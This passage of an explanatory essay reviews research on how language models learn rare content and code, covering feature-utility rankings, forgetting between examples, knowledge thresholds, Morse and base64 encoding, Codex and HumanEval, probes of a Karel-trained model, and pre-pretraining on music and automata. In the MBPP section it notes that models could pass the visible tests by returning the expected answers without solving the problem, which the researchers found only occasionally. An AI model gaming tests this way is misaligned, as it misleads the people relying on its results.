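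On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people, over five million times as many as BLOOM has. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and neither figure should be trusted much, because the extrapolation extends so far. They also didn't expect more web text to help much. When they ranked the questions by number of relevant documents, the order was nearly the same in five corpora collected by different groups, so a new crawl would mostly repeat facts that were already common.

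Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on knowledge that appears infrequently.

Facts are especially hard to learn from few examples, though. Learning where Dante was born doesn't help a model predict any other poet's birthplace, whereas every guitar tab on the web is another example of the same conventions. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their result extends beyond trivia, for instance to predicting source code.

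### Which features a model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ask what a large model learns that a small one doesn't. They begin with the usual formula for how the average loss falls:

```
L = L0 + A / M^α + B / D^β
```

*M* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. With unlimited data the last term disappears but the middle one stays, so a small model's loss remains above the floor however long it trains. If a large model has the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote (0.46 and 0.51) imply that a model up to about four times smaller could match it given unlimited data, but an even smaller one never could. The formula may not hold for that much data, and it describes only the average,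 so we can't use it to identify which content the small model misses.

To find out, they built a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its input is a list of random numbers, and it has to carry out a mixture of tasks. Each task requires certain weighted sums of the inputs, which I'll call its features, and no two tasks need the same ones. The model first compresses the input into *N* internal numbers and then computes its answer from those. *N* is the model's width, and it can keep *N* features in total. Each feature has a utility:

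```
utility = (frequency of the task) × (weight of the feature)
```

A feature's weight is how much the loss on its task falls if the model keeps the feature. The average loss counts each task in proportion to its frequency, so keeping a feature lowers the average by the task's frequency times the feature's weight, which is the feature's utility. A model of width *N* therefore gets the lowest average loss by keeping the *N* features with the highest utility.

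Suppose that 99% of the examples are prose and 1% are tablature. In both, let the first feature have a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. (These numbers are invented.) The first five places in the ranking all go to prose, and the next five are:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | sixth prose feature | 0.99 × 1/32 = 0.0309 |
| 7 | seventh prose feature | 0.99 × 1/64 = 0.0155 |
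| 8 | first tablature feature | 0.01 × 1 = 0.0100 |
| 9 | eighth prose feature | 0.99 × 1/128 = 0.0077 |
| 10 | second tablature feature | 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.0050 |

A model of width 7 uses all its dimensions for prose and learns nothing about tablature. At width 8 it learns the first tablature feature, which removes half of its loss on tabs, and at width 10 it learns the second, which removes another quarter.

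The narrow model has enough room to learn tablature. If it trained on tabs alone, its seven places would remove 99% of the loss. It doesn't learn tablature from the mixed data because the seventh prose feature reduces the average loss more than the first tablature feature would. Doubling the share of tablature to 2% would help as much as the extra width, since the first tablature feature would then have a utility of 0.02 and rank seventh. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

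Complexity matters because it divides the weight among more features. If tablature had the same total weight divided evenly among ten features, each would have a weight of 0.2 and a utility of 0.002. The model would learn the first of them only at width 10, and the whole notation only at width 19.

When Huang and colleagues trained such models on mixtures of 32 tasks, the losses followed the rule closely. In runs where the rarer tasks were also more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. The tasks below the cut-off stayed unlearned even when they extended training from 100,000 steps to a million.

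A language model is much more complicated than this, and nobody can predict from its width how many notations it will learn. Real notations also share features, such as the alignment of columns, and the utility of a shared feature adds up across all the notations that need it. A model is most likely to miss the features that only one rare notation needs.

### Forgetting between examples

The ranking describes the result of training. Each tab in the corpus still changes a narrow model's weights a little during training, so something must undo those changes.

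Huang and colleagues show how this happens with a model of width 1 and two tasks, one common and one rare. The model's single feature is a direction, which we can describe by its angle θ from the direction that the common task needs. At 0° the model does the common task perfectly and fails the rare one, and at 90° it's the other way round. Every rare example increases the angle slightly, and every common example reduces it. Near zero, a run of *G* common examples leaves

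```
θ ≈ θ0 × (1 − 2η)^G
```

where θ0 is the angle at the start of the run and η is the size of each training step. With η at 0.01, about 13% of the angle is left after 100 common examples and 0.004% after 500. If the next rare example comes after 500 common ones, the model practically has to start again. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

In a wider model, the common tasks change the weights less, because their updates shrink as the model's errors on them shrink. Whether the model then keeps a rare feature depends on the least useful common feature that the rare one would have to displace. At width 8 in the table, that is the eighth prose feature, with a utility of 0.0077, and the model keeps the tablature feature. At width 7, it is the seventh prose feature, with a utility of 0.0155, and further training on prose removes the tablature feature again.

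To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, keeping the total number the same. Narrow models learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide models retained enough to improve from one batch to the next.

### A test in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained models from the Allen Institute's OLMo family on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma v1.7, an open corpus. The models' nominal sizes range from 4 million to 4 billion weights, and their full counts from 7 million to 4.7 billion.

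The researchers inserted examples of two invented tasks into this corpus. They picked 100 tokens at random and secretly numbered them from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task consists of two of these tokens and a label showing whether the first has the lower number. In `address analyze pony`, `pony` is the label meaning that `address` has a lower number than `analyze`. In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

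The numbers themselves never appear in the text. There are 10,000 possible pairs per task, and the team kept half out of training as a test. To handle an unseen pair, a model has to work out from the examples how the 100 tokens relate to each other.

The examples appeared at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per token of text. For the comparison task, the lowest frequency is one example in about 42 million tokens. Over the full 50,000 batches, a model would train on roughly 5,000 examples, about one for each training pair.

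Larger models learned rarer tasks, but how much size mattered depended on the task's frequency. When the comparison task appeared between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ times per token, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it once they reached the same loss on ordinary text, though the larger ones needed less data to get there. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. At that frequency, two models with the same average loss could differ a lot on the rare task. This is expected because the task has almost no weight in the average.

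Low training loss on these tasks doesn't show that a model has learned the rule, because 5,000 pairs are few enough to memorise. A model that had only memorised them would have to guess on held-out pairs, and would be right about half the time on comparison and 1% of the time on addition. The larger models did well on the held-out pairs too. For the comparison task, the team found a single direction in a model's internal activity that put the 100 tokens in order. Replacing one example's value along this direction with another's changed the answer as predicted 96% of the time, so the model was using the order to answer.

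Modular addition was harder. Only the larger models showed "grokking", and only at the higher frequencies. In grokking, a model that has already memorised its training examples begins much later to get new ones right. Huang and colleagues think memorising may be a necessary stage for rare tasks, because a model has to retain scattered examples until it has enough to find the rule. If so, a model that can recite famous guitar solos but can't write a new one may be partway to learning tablature, though it may never get further.

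The spacing of the comparison examples mattered here too. Loss on the task was higher when the team inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when it inserted one in each batch, although the total was the same. Inserting them in small groups made almost no difference.

The team also checked for interference in the weights, using the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.00008, give or take 0.02, for the billion-weight model and 0.10, give or take 0.09, for the 20-million-weight model. Ordinary text thus hardly disturbed what the larger model had learned about the task but kept disturbing what the smaller one had learned. I find this less convincing than the spacing experiment, since a positive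 average would mean that ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task. The large variation between batches fits the forgetting account better than the average does.

Larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example, and Huang and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary to their own. They didn't test models at the largest scales or models trained on far more data than is usual for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo normally learns, so extremely rare content might behave differently. In the OLMo runs they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The invented tasks have nothing in common with the rest of the corpus, which makes the experiment clean but the tasks unlike most real notations.

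### Abrupt thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a much sharper boundary. They mixed ordinary web text with short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. A model with 410 million weights memorised almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture, and about 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%. The biographies covered 1.28 million people, so each person's share of the mixture was tiny.

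Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-weight model trained on each one about 3,000 times still scored close to zero. For shares above 40%, the training time needed grew in proportion as the share fell. Below 40%, it grew faster and faster, to more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. If a fact accounts for a share *f* of the predictions, one bit of the model's capacity spent on it lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The alternative is to spend that bit on web text, where the benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls as *A*/*M*^α, where *M* now stands for the model's capacity, the benefit of one more bit is α*A*/*M*^(α+1).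 Storing the fact pays off only when *f* is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is

```
f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)
```

The fitted loss curve predicted an exponent of 1.28, but the measured one was 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer.

This is the same accounting as in Huang and colleagues' ranking, but applied to facts instead of features. If many facts are just below the threshold, removing some while keeping their total share of the training mixture fixed can push the rest above it. Gu and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned almost none of its 1.28 million biographies. Keeping half of them raised its accuracy to 37%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. By the same logic, a notation that people write in five incompatible ways would be harder to learn than its total share of the corpus suggests.

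One of their experiments is closer to learning a notation. They trained models on examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, with coordinates from 0 to 99. About 99 million questions are possible, far too many to memorise from the examples, so a model has to learn the procedure. The same abrupt thresholds appeared in both model size and the slope examples' share of the training mixture.

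### Where the accounts disagree

Accuracy on rare trivia rises gradually in Kandpal and colleagues' study, while accuracy on invented biographies jumps in Gu and colleagues'. Averaging could explain much of this difference. Real questions vary in wording and difficulty, so each may have its own threshold, and averaging many jumps at different points produces a gradual rise. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in varied real-world data for this reason. They also estimated thresholds for three families of released models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the web mentions a fact. The popularity threshold generally fell as model size increased, roughly following a power law, though the exponent differed between families.

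The forecasts are harder to reconcile. With the exponent from the biographies, learning facts 100 times rarer takes a model about 55 times larger. For BLOOM, that would be around 10 trillion weights, far fewer than the other forecast of 10¹⁸. I wouldn't rely on either figure, because the first comes from uniform biographies and fairly small models and the second from a very long extrapolation. But scaling would reach a lot of rare content if the first is right, and very little if the second is.

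It also matters whether we count examples or measure their share of the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents and suggested that training several times on the same text might help a model memorise more. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 3,000 repetitions had no effect while the share stayed below the threshold. A corpus ten times larger with the same proportion of tabs would contain ten times as many examples, but might therefore improve a small model's tablature very little. Above the threshold, more data does help, and in the OLMo runs it let smaller models catch up on content of moderate frequency.

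To explain what stops a small model from learning rare content, Gu and colleagues assume that training divides the model's limited capacity optimally among kinds of content, as in the knapsack problem. Under this assumption, only each kind's total share of the data matters, not whether its examples arrive evenly or in clumps. Huang and colleagues found that clumping does matter, so the knapsack model is incomplete. Forgetting may be how ordinary training gets close to the optimal allocation, with extra losses when the gaps between examples are long. Their account also fits the observation that developers can often use post-training to teach a small model a skill it didn't learn from the corpus.

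Both accounts imply that a small model's failure to learn rare content is weak evidence that a large one will fail too. Developers often test data mixtures on small models first, and Gu and colleagues warn that these tests may give no indication of what a larger model would learn from a rare source.

### Morse code, a half-learned notation

Morse code gives each letter a fixed pattern of dots and dashes, so anyone with the table can encode any sentence. In *GPT-3 Catching Fish in Morse Code*, Kinniment (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a post-trained version of GPT-3, without giving it any examples. The model could write out the whole alphabet in Morse, and it encoded "hello world" perfectly, but most other phrases came out as some version of "I CAUGHT THE FISH". It encoded "spectrality" as the Morse for "S CAUGHT THE FISH", and "What is your name" as the Morse for "WHT IS AVE YOU A THE NISH".

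These outputs are nearly always valid Morse, with real letters and slashes between the words. The model had learned what Morse looks like, the table of letters, and a few stock messages, but it hadn't reliably learned to encode a word letter by letter.

Tokenisation makes that step harder than it looks, because the model has to recall how the words behind its tokens are spelled. A commenter under the post counted 18 different tokens for the Morse alphabet and its separators, where a person sees four characters. Given "qzj", which the tokeniser splits into single letters, the model wrote "QUQ", which has the right length and first letter. After another commenter gave it a worked example that split a sentence into letters before encoding each one, the model encoded "what is your name" with one letter wrong. So the model had most of what it needed, but whether it used that knowledge depended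 on the prompt.

The utility rule is a plausible explanation. Tables of the Morse alphabet appear on many web pages, and one stored table helps to predict all of them. Encoding a new sentence helps only on the much rarer pages that print a long message in Morse with its translation, and it also requires spelling, so the encoding procedure would have lower utility than the table. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the fish phrase may not come from the corpus. Kinniment found no obvious source for it. The preceding version of the model produced the phrase even more often, while an even older version failed in different ways, so post-training may be the cause.

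Later models do better, though the evidence is patchy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested how well models decode ciphers, including Morse and Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five symbols. Both take up many more tokens than the plain text (6.9 and 7.9 times as many), yet the models decoded Morse far better. The researchers attribute this to the abundance of Morse in training text, though two Mistral models still decoded it poorly. In *Visual Morse code Generation Tests with LLM Models*, an informal trial by one user, GPT-5 held a conversation in Morse and produced new, sensible sentences.

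The evidence is firmer for base64, which programs use to encode any data as ordinary characters. It is more awkward than Morse because it splits the data into groups of six bits, so one input letter can affect two output characters. In *Base64Bench*, where models had to encode and decode without tools or written-out reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.7%, and GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting scored 65.8%. The benchmark's creator takes this as a sign that the models run something like an algorithm and don't just recall stored strings. The scores don't show why these models succeed where GPT-3 struggled with a simpler code, because model size, training corpora and post-training have all changed since 2022.

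## Code, and its effect on other abilities

Researchers know more about code than about any other non-prose content, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, and no such test exists for something like a guitar tab. The two boldest claims about non-prose content also concern code. One is that a model can learn to program from web pages nobody chose for that purpose, and the other is that training on code makes it better at tasks unrelated to programming.

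### From GPT-3 to Codex

OpenAI's researchers noticed early on that GPT-3 could write simple Python functions from a docstring, the short English description that programmers put at the top of a function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) calls this ability rudimentary. It still excited the researchers, because GPT-3 had not been trained for it and a model trained on a great deal of code might do far better. They trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights for another 100 billion tokens on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They called the result Codex, and a separate production version of it went into the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

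For Codex, OpenAI modified GPT-3's tokeniser, which used many tokens for indentation. It added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed for code by about 30%.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and its docstring, and the model has to write the rest. The finished function is run automatically on an average of 7.7 tests and has to pass them all. The problems were written by hand because GitHub already holds answers to many published ones. Similarity to the reference solution doesn't count toward the score, because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than working ones did.

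The score is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the *c* attempts that worked, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

*C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the 200 are all wrong. If 10 of the 200 are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@100 is 99.9%. A pass rate therefore means little without the number of attempts the model had.

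With one attempt per HumanEval problem, the largest Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, solved 11.4% (11.6% in the more detailed results), and GPT-3 solved none. But the largest GPT model named in the results has 12 billion weights, while the GPT-3 behind the 2020 demonstrations had 175 billion. HumanEval also gives the model no solved examples, and good prompts mattered a lot for GPT-3. The score of zero is therefore good evidence that a mid-sized GPT model couldn't program from a docstring alone, but much weaker evidence about what the full-sized model had learned.

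### Why GPT-J did better

GPT-J's training text was the Pile, about 8% of which is code from GitHub. The natural conclusion is that the GitHub code made the difference. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, provide the numbers to check it. They list how many tokens of code, and of Python in particular, each model saw in training:

| Model | Weights | Code tokens | Python tokens | pass@1 | pass@100 |
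|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 22.8 billion | 3.1 billion | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 28.8 billion | 3.9 billion | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 31.9 billion | 4.3 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 30.5 billion | 4.1 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 39 billion | 2.5 billion | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 26 billion | 26 billion | 3.6% | 15.0% |
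| Codex | 300 million | 100 billion | 100 billion | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The GPT-Neo models were also trained on the Pile, so GitHub made up the same share of the training text for every model in the first four rows. Their scores still range from under 1% to nearly 12%. Model size must account for most of that difference, because the number of Python tokens barely changes.

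Size can't explain why GPT-J beat a GPT model twice as large, or why GPT models comparable in size to GPT-Neo scored near zero even with 100 attempts per problem. The cause is presumably in the data. GitHub is the obvious candidate, but the Pile also includes Stack Exchange, whose English questions and code answers closely resemble HumanEval's problems and solutions. Xu and colleagues' code counts for the Pile models equal the GitHub share alone, so they exclude Stack Exchange. GPT-3's corpus and the Pile also differ in the papers and maths they contain and in how their builders cleaned web pages. To isolate GitHub's effect, somebody would have to train the same model on the Pile with and without it, and neither team did.

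The amount of code looks even less decisive in the lower half of the table. CodeParrot trained only on Python, and on over six times as much of it as the GPT-Neo model of similar size, but it scored lower. PolyCoder, which Xu and colleagues trained only on code in 12 languages, finished slightly behind the GPT-Neo model with the same number of weights. They suggest that English text helps, especially text about programming, but the GPT-Neo models also trained on about ten times as many tokens in total, which could also explain the difference. Codex, which combined a lot of code with a long training run, did slightly better with 300 million weights than GPT-J did with 6 billion.

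### Learning to program from web pages

The best test of code as incidental content came from Google in the same year. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested models with 244 million to 137 billion weights that had trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. The corpus didn't specifically include source files, but it did include about 13.8 million pages, holding 18.7 billion tokens, from sites with code on them, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites.

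That is about 0.7% of the corpus's 2.81 trillion tokens, but still more than half as many tokens as GPT-J saw from GitHub. The count for Google's pages, however, includes the English around the code. Google also somewhat oversampled pages that contained code, so its inclusion wasn't wholly incidental.

Austin and colleagues had people with basic Python skills write 974 short problems, each with three tests, and called the set MBPP, for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Their prompts, unlike HumanEval's, showed the model several solved problems first. The largest model solved 59.6% of the 500 test problems. It had 80 attempts at each and needed only one to pass, so this figure isn't comparable with Codex's 28.8%. Over 80 attempts, a problem the model gets right one time in a hundred has a 55% chance of counting as solved.

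The prompt also contained the three tests that the program had to pass, so a model could pass them without solving the problem by returning just those answers. Austin and colleagues ran further tests and found that this happened only occasionally. They also found little overlap between the solutions and the training text. The number of problems solved rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

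Two smaller results suggest that the model knew more Python than its first score reflected. Further training on only 374 problems raised most models' scores by about 10 percentage points, and that many short functions are far too few to teach a programming language. Rewriting unclear questions helped even more, raising the same kind of model's score from 63% to 79% on 100 problems that had both an original and an edited version.

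So a very large model, given a helpful prompt, could write short programs after training on pages that nobody had written or collected to teach a model to code. Today's leading models can't show whether such pages are enough, because developers now deliberately add code to the training data, as described earlier, and also train models on whether their programs work.

OpenAI's Codex-S was an early step toward using tests in training. Chen and colleagues gathered about 50,000 problems from programming contests and open-source projects, discarded those that Codex failed in all 100 attempts, and trained Codex further on correct solutions to the rest. This raised its pass@1 to 37.7%. Reinforcement learning goes further by having the model write programs, running tests on them, and training the model to make successful attempts more likely.

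Training on test results changes the model's objective as well as its training data. A model trained only to predict text should follow careless code with more careless code, and Codex did. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, it wrote worse programs than it was capable of, even when explicitly told to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size. A version trained to write docstrings picked up other habits from its sources, and described one piece of code with "I just found this function online". Training on test results directly penalises the habit of following buggy code with worse code.

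### Does a model learn what programs do?

A model could write a working function by stitching together familiar lines without representing what any of them does. Some results from 2021 are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining together simple text operations from a set of 13, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten. Austin and colleagues asked their models to give the output of a program for a particular input. Even the best models generally got it wrong, including after training on the task.

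In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) examined the internals of a model trained on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations, with no loops or conditions. Each training example contains five pairs of grids, showing the state before and after the program runs, followed by the program. The training text never includes the grids after each intermediate operation.

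Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million weights from scratch on this text, only to predict the next token. They then gave it 10,000 new sets of before-and-after grids and restricted its choices to valid operations. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned every starting grid into the correct final one. For the first half of training, the model mostly repeated itself. Over the next quarter, it learned what typical programs look like, but the share of correct ones rose only from 10% to 25%. Nearly all the rest of the improvement came in the last quarter.

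Probes were used to test whether the model kept track of the robot while writing a program. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model. These probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each operation the model wrote. At the end of the model's training, accuracy averaged over the three features was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for a two-layer network. During the second half of training, these scores rose almost in step with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

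The main objection to this kind of evidence is that the probe may be working out the program's results itself. If the model stored only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, a probe trained on the right answers could learn to run the program, and its success would be no evidence that the model had learned what `move` means.

Jin and Rinard answered this by changing the meanings of the operations and leaving the model alone. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In the other they scrambled the operations, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left, and so on. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules and trained new probes to predict this from the same internal numbers. If the model held only a list of operations, the new rules should be as easy to learn as the real ones. They were harder:

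| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

This is good evidence that the model represents some of the robot's real state, but how much is less clear. The scrambled language may be inherently harder to follow, because four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in real Karel. The swapped language avoids this problem because its paths are mirror images of the real ones, but the drop there is only about 2 to 6 points. We'd expect a small drop even if the model tracked the robot perfectly, since a probe can fairly easily derive a mirrored path from the real one. The two-layer probe also still reached 76% on the scrambled rules, so a strong probe can work out a lot by itself.

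Jin and Rinard also report that the probes could predict the robot's state one or two operations ahead, before the model had written those operations. Two operations ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, only slightly above the 75.6% that someone would get by knowing the current state exactly and assuming it would not change. One operation ahead, that assumption scores higher than the probe.

The experiment is consistent with the earlier failures at running programs. Every Karel program came with five demonstrations of its effect, and the language has only five operations. Code on the web comes with its output much less often. When text shows the effects of programs, predicting that text can teach a model part of what programs do, so a corpus of bare source files may teach quite different things from a corpus of tutorials with printed results.

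### Mixing code into English

By 2022, many of the best models had been trained on a lot of code and were also better at reasoning, so some researchers suspected that the code was responsible. The evidence was poor because it mostly came from comparing finished models that differed in many ways. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2025) describes one experiment in which the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the model without code on about 26.5 billion, so the first might have done better simply because it was trained for longer.

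In their own experiment, they trained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of C4, whose filters had removed nearly all code, and the Pile's GitHub files. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the English with code. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of English and added up to the same amount of code. To separate the effect of code from that of more text, they also trained English-only models on the same total number of tokens as the models in this second series. They repeated each run from five random starting points.

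The clearest gain came on a task of translating English sentences into a formal notation, roughly like this:

```
A dog saw the hat.   →   see(agent = dog, theme = hat)
```

The hard test items use familiar grammar in an unfamiliar place. For instance, a model that has learned from sentences where a phrase like "on the mat" describes the object is tested on one where it describes the subject. In the simpler of two notations, the fitted line for accuracy on these items rises by 14.7 percentage points in the first series as code goes from 0 to 100% of the training mixture, and by 16.5 in the second. The mixtures in the second series contained at most 50% code, so the gain over the range tested was about 8 points. In the more complicated notation, the models got almost none of the hard items right with any amount of code.

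Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code were better at deciding which word belongs in which slot. In most conditions, more code didn't make the models' brackets any better balanced, which suggests that the improvement didn't come merely from learning to close brackets.

Arithmetic improved too, more so for longer numbers. When code replaced English, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code and then shrank. Some of this improvement may hardly count as transfer, because programs are full of numbers and calculations that give direct practice.

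More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what the parts of words mean, working out what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. The loss on passive sentences also appeared in the second series, where every model had seen the same amount of English. Petty and colleagues suspect that code dilutes the habits a model learns from language. The utility ranking in the previous section suggests, more specifically, that raising the share of code pushes some features of English below the cut-off for a model of this size. If so, the loss should shrink in larger models.

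On the multiple-choice tasks in BigBench, a broad collection of tests, replacing English with code in the training data increased the spread of results (p = 0.0002) and improved the upper quartile (p = 0.006). The average didn't change significantly (p = 0.10). The paper's conclusion that code tends to improve performance overall is generous. On these numbers, code makes a small model distinctly better at some things and worse at others.

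*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) also held the total amount of data constant, and tested models with up to about 2.8 billion weights. According to Petty and colleagues, it too found that world knowledge suffers as the share of code rises, and that performance on language tasks falls once code exceeds 25%. The two studies agree on world knowledge but only partly on language, because Petty and colleagues' smaller models had no such safe range on several language tasks. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Petty and colleagues did not test how post-training affects these results.

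Training on one programming language can also improve a model's predictions in another. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits and can be read as the number of equally likely choices for the next token. On new Python files, PolyCoder had a perplexity of 3.18 and CodeParrot 2.95, although CodeParrot was trained on ten times as much Python. PolyCoder's training on Java, C and other languages must have made up for much of the difference, with some help from its larger size. This transfer has limits, however, since CodeParrot, which was trained only on Python, had a perplexity of 6.8 on Java and 19 on C. If a rarer notation resembles code, a model can learn a good part of what it needs for that notation from code.

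English seems to help less when code is plentiful. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to perform better if it started from a GPT model already trained on English, but found that this only made training faster. Codex ended up no better than a model trained on code from random weights.

### Music and automata before language

Any effect of code on language tasks might come only from the English words in it. A stricter experiment is to train a model on sequences without words before training it on language. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020) reported an early version, using music among other things. Interest in the idea, now usually called pre-pretraining, revived in 2025 and 2026.

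Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, compared several kinds of first-stage data in one set-up. Their models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, began with one of the following:

- piano music, written as a sequence of numbers for notes, timing and pedal
- sentences from an artificial grammar modelled on English
- cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule
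- protein sequences
- random numbers

The team then replaced the model's token representations so that no meaning could carry over, and trained the model on English, Dutch and Chinese.

Music, the artificial grammars and the simpler automata helped most. In the best cases, the model needed only about 60% as many tokens, counting both stages, to reach the final loss of a model trained only on language. Proteins gave a small advantage and, surprisingly, random numbers did too. Training first on English Wikipedia helped far more than any of these.

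On tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, the advantage nearly disappeared. Only Wikipedia helped reliably, by a little over one percentage point, and music had almost no effect. Even on tests of syntax, where a grammar or music would be most likely to help, no first stage improved the score by more than two points. Either the lower loss came from aspects of text that the tests don't cover, or the tests are too coarse to detect such small gains.

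Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) got stronger results with larger models, from 400 million to 3 billion weights, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their automata run on a 12 by 12 grid, where a small neural network with random weights determines how each cell changes. Every sequence comes from a new random network, so a model can't memorise the rule and has to work it out from the first few grids, then apply it to the next. This is in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the prompt alone.

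After only 164 million tokens of this, the models had 4 to 6% lower perplexity on web text, maths and code than models that started from random weights, and they learned up to 1.6 times as fast. A 6% drop in perplexity is about 0.09 bits per token, which is hundreds of times as much as the average loss would fall if a model mastered a notation that makes up 0.01% of a corpus.

The improvement on tasks was again smaller and less consistent. On a set of school maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a small version of BigBench with four attempts, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. On HumanEval, the gain with a single attempt wasn't statistically significant.

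In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training first on automata worked better than training first on ordinary web text, even when the web text had ten times as many tokens. That seems to contradict the result with Wikipedia. The most likely explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the two teams used very different amounts of language data after the first stage. Veitsman and colleagues worked with a small corpus, so extra English supplied words and facts that the model would otherwise have lacked. Lee and colleagues went on to train on 4 to 98 billion tokens. At that scale, another billion tokens of web text adds little that the model won't see anyway, while the automata offer something different.

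Pretraining on text can also help models learn tasks that involve little language. Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, trained pretrained models on 19 such tasks, including calculations, recognising patterns in strings, and reasoning about strings. These models did much better than similar ones without pretraining. The advantage remained when the pretraining was on computer code or on text generated from artificial languages.

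### Shared structure, a better start, or cleaner data

These gains have at least three possible explanations. The two kinds of data might require the same operations, such as copying an earlier item, matching a closing bracket to its opening one, or inferring a rule from examples. The first stage of training may only bring the weights into a range from which later training goes more smoothly, whatever the data contained. Code may also help simply because it displaces worse text, since programmers run tools that catch mistakes in their files and few people do that for a web page.

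Cleaner data can't explain the results with automata, because the automata data contain no prose. Lee and colleagues also tried the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu as the first stage of training, and this worked less well than starting with automata. Cleaner data could still explain the results for mixtures with code, but if quality were all that mattered, Petty and colleagues should have seen gains across the board. Instead, they saw losses on general knowledge and English grammar. Settling the question would require replacing the code with equally careful prose.

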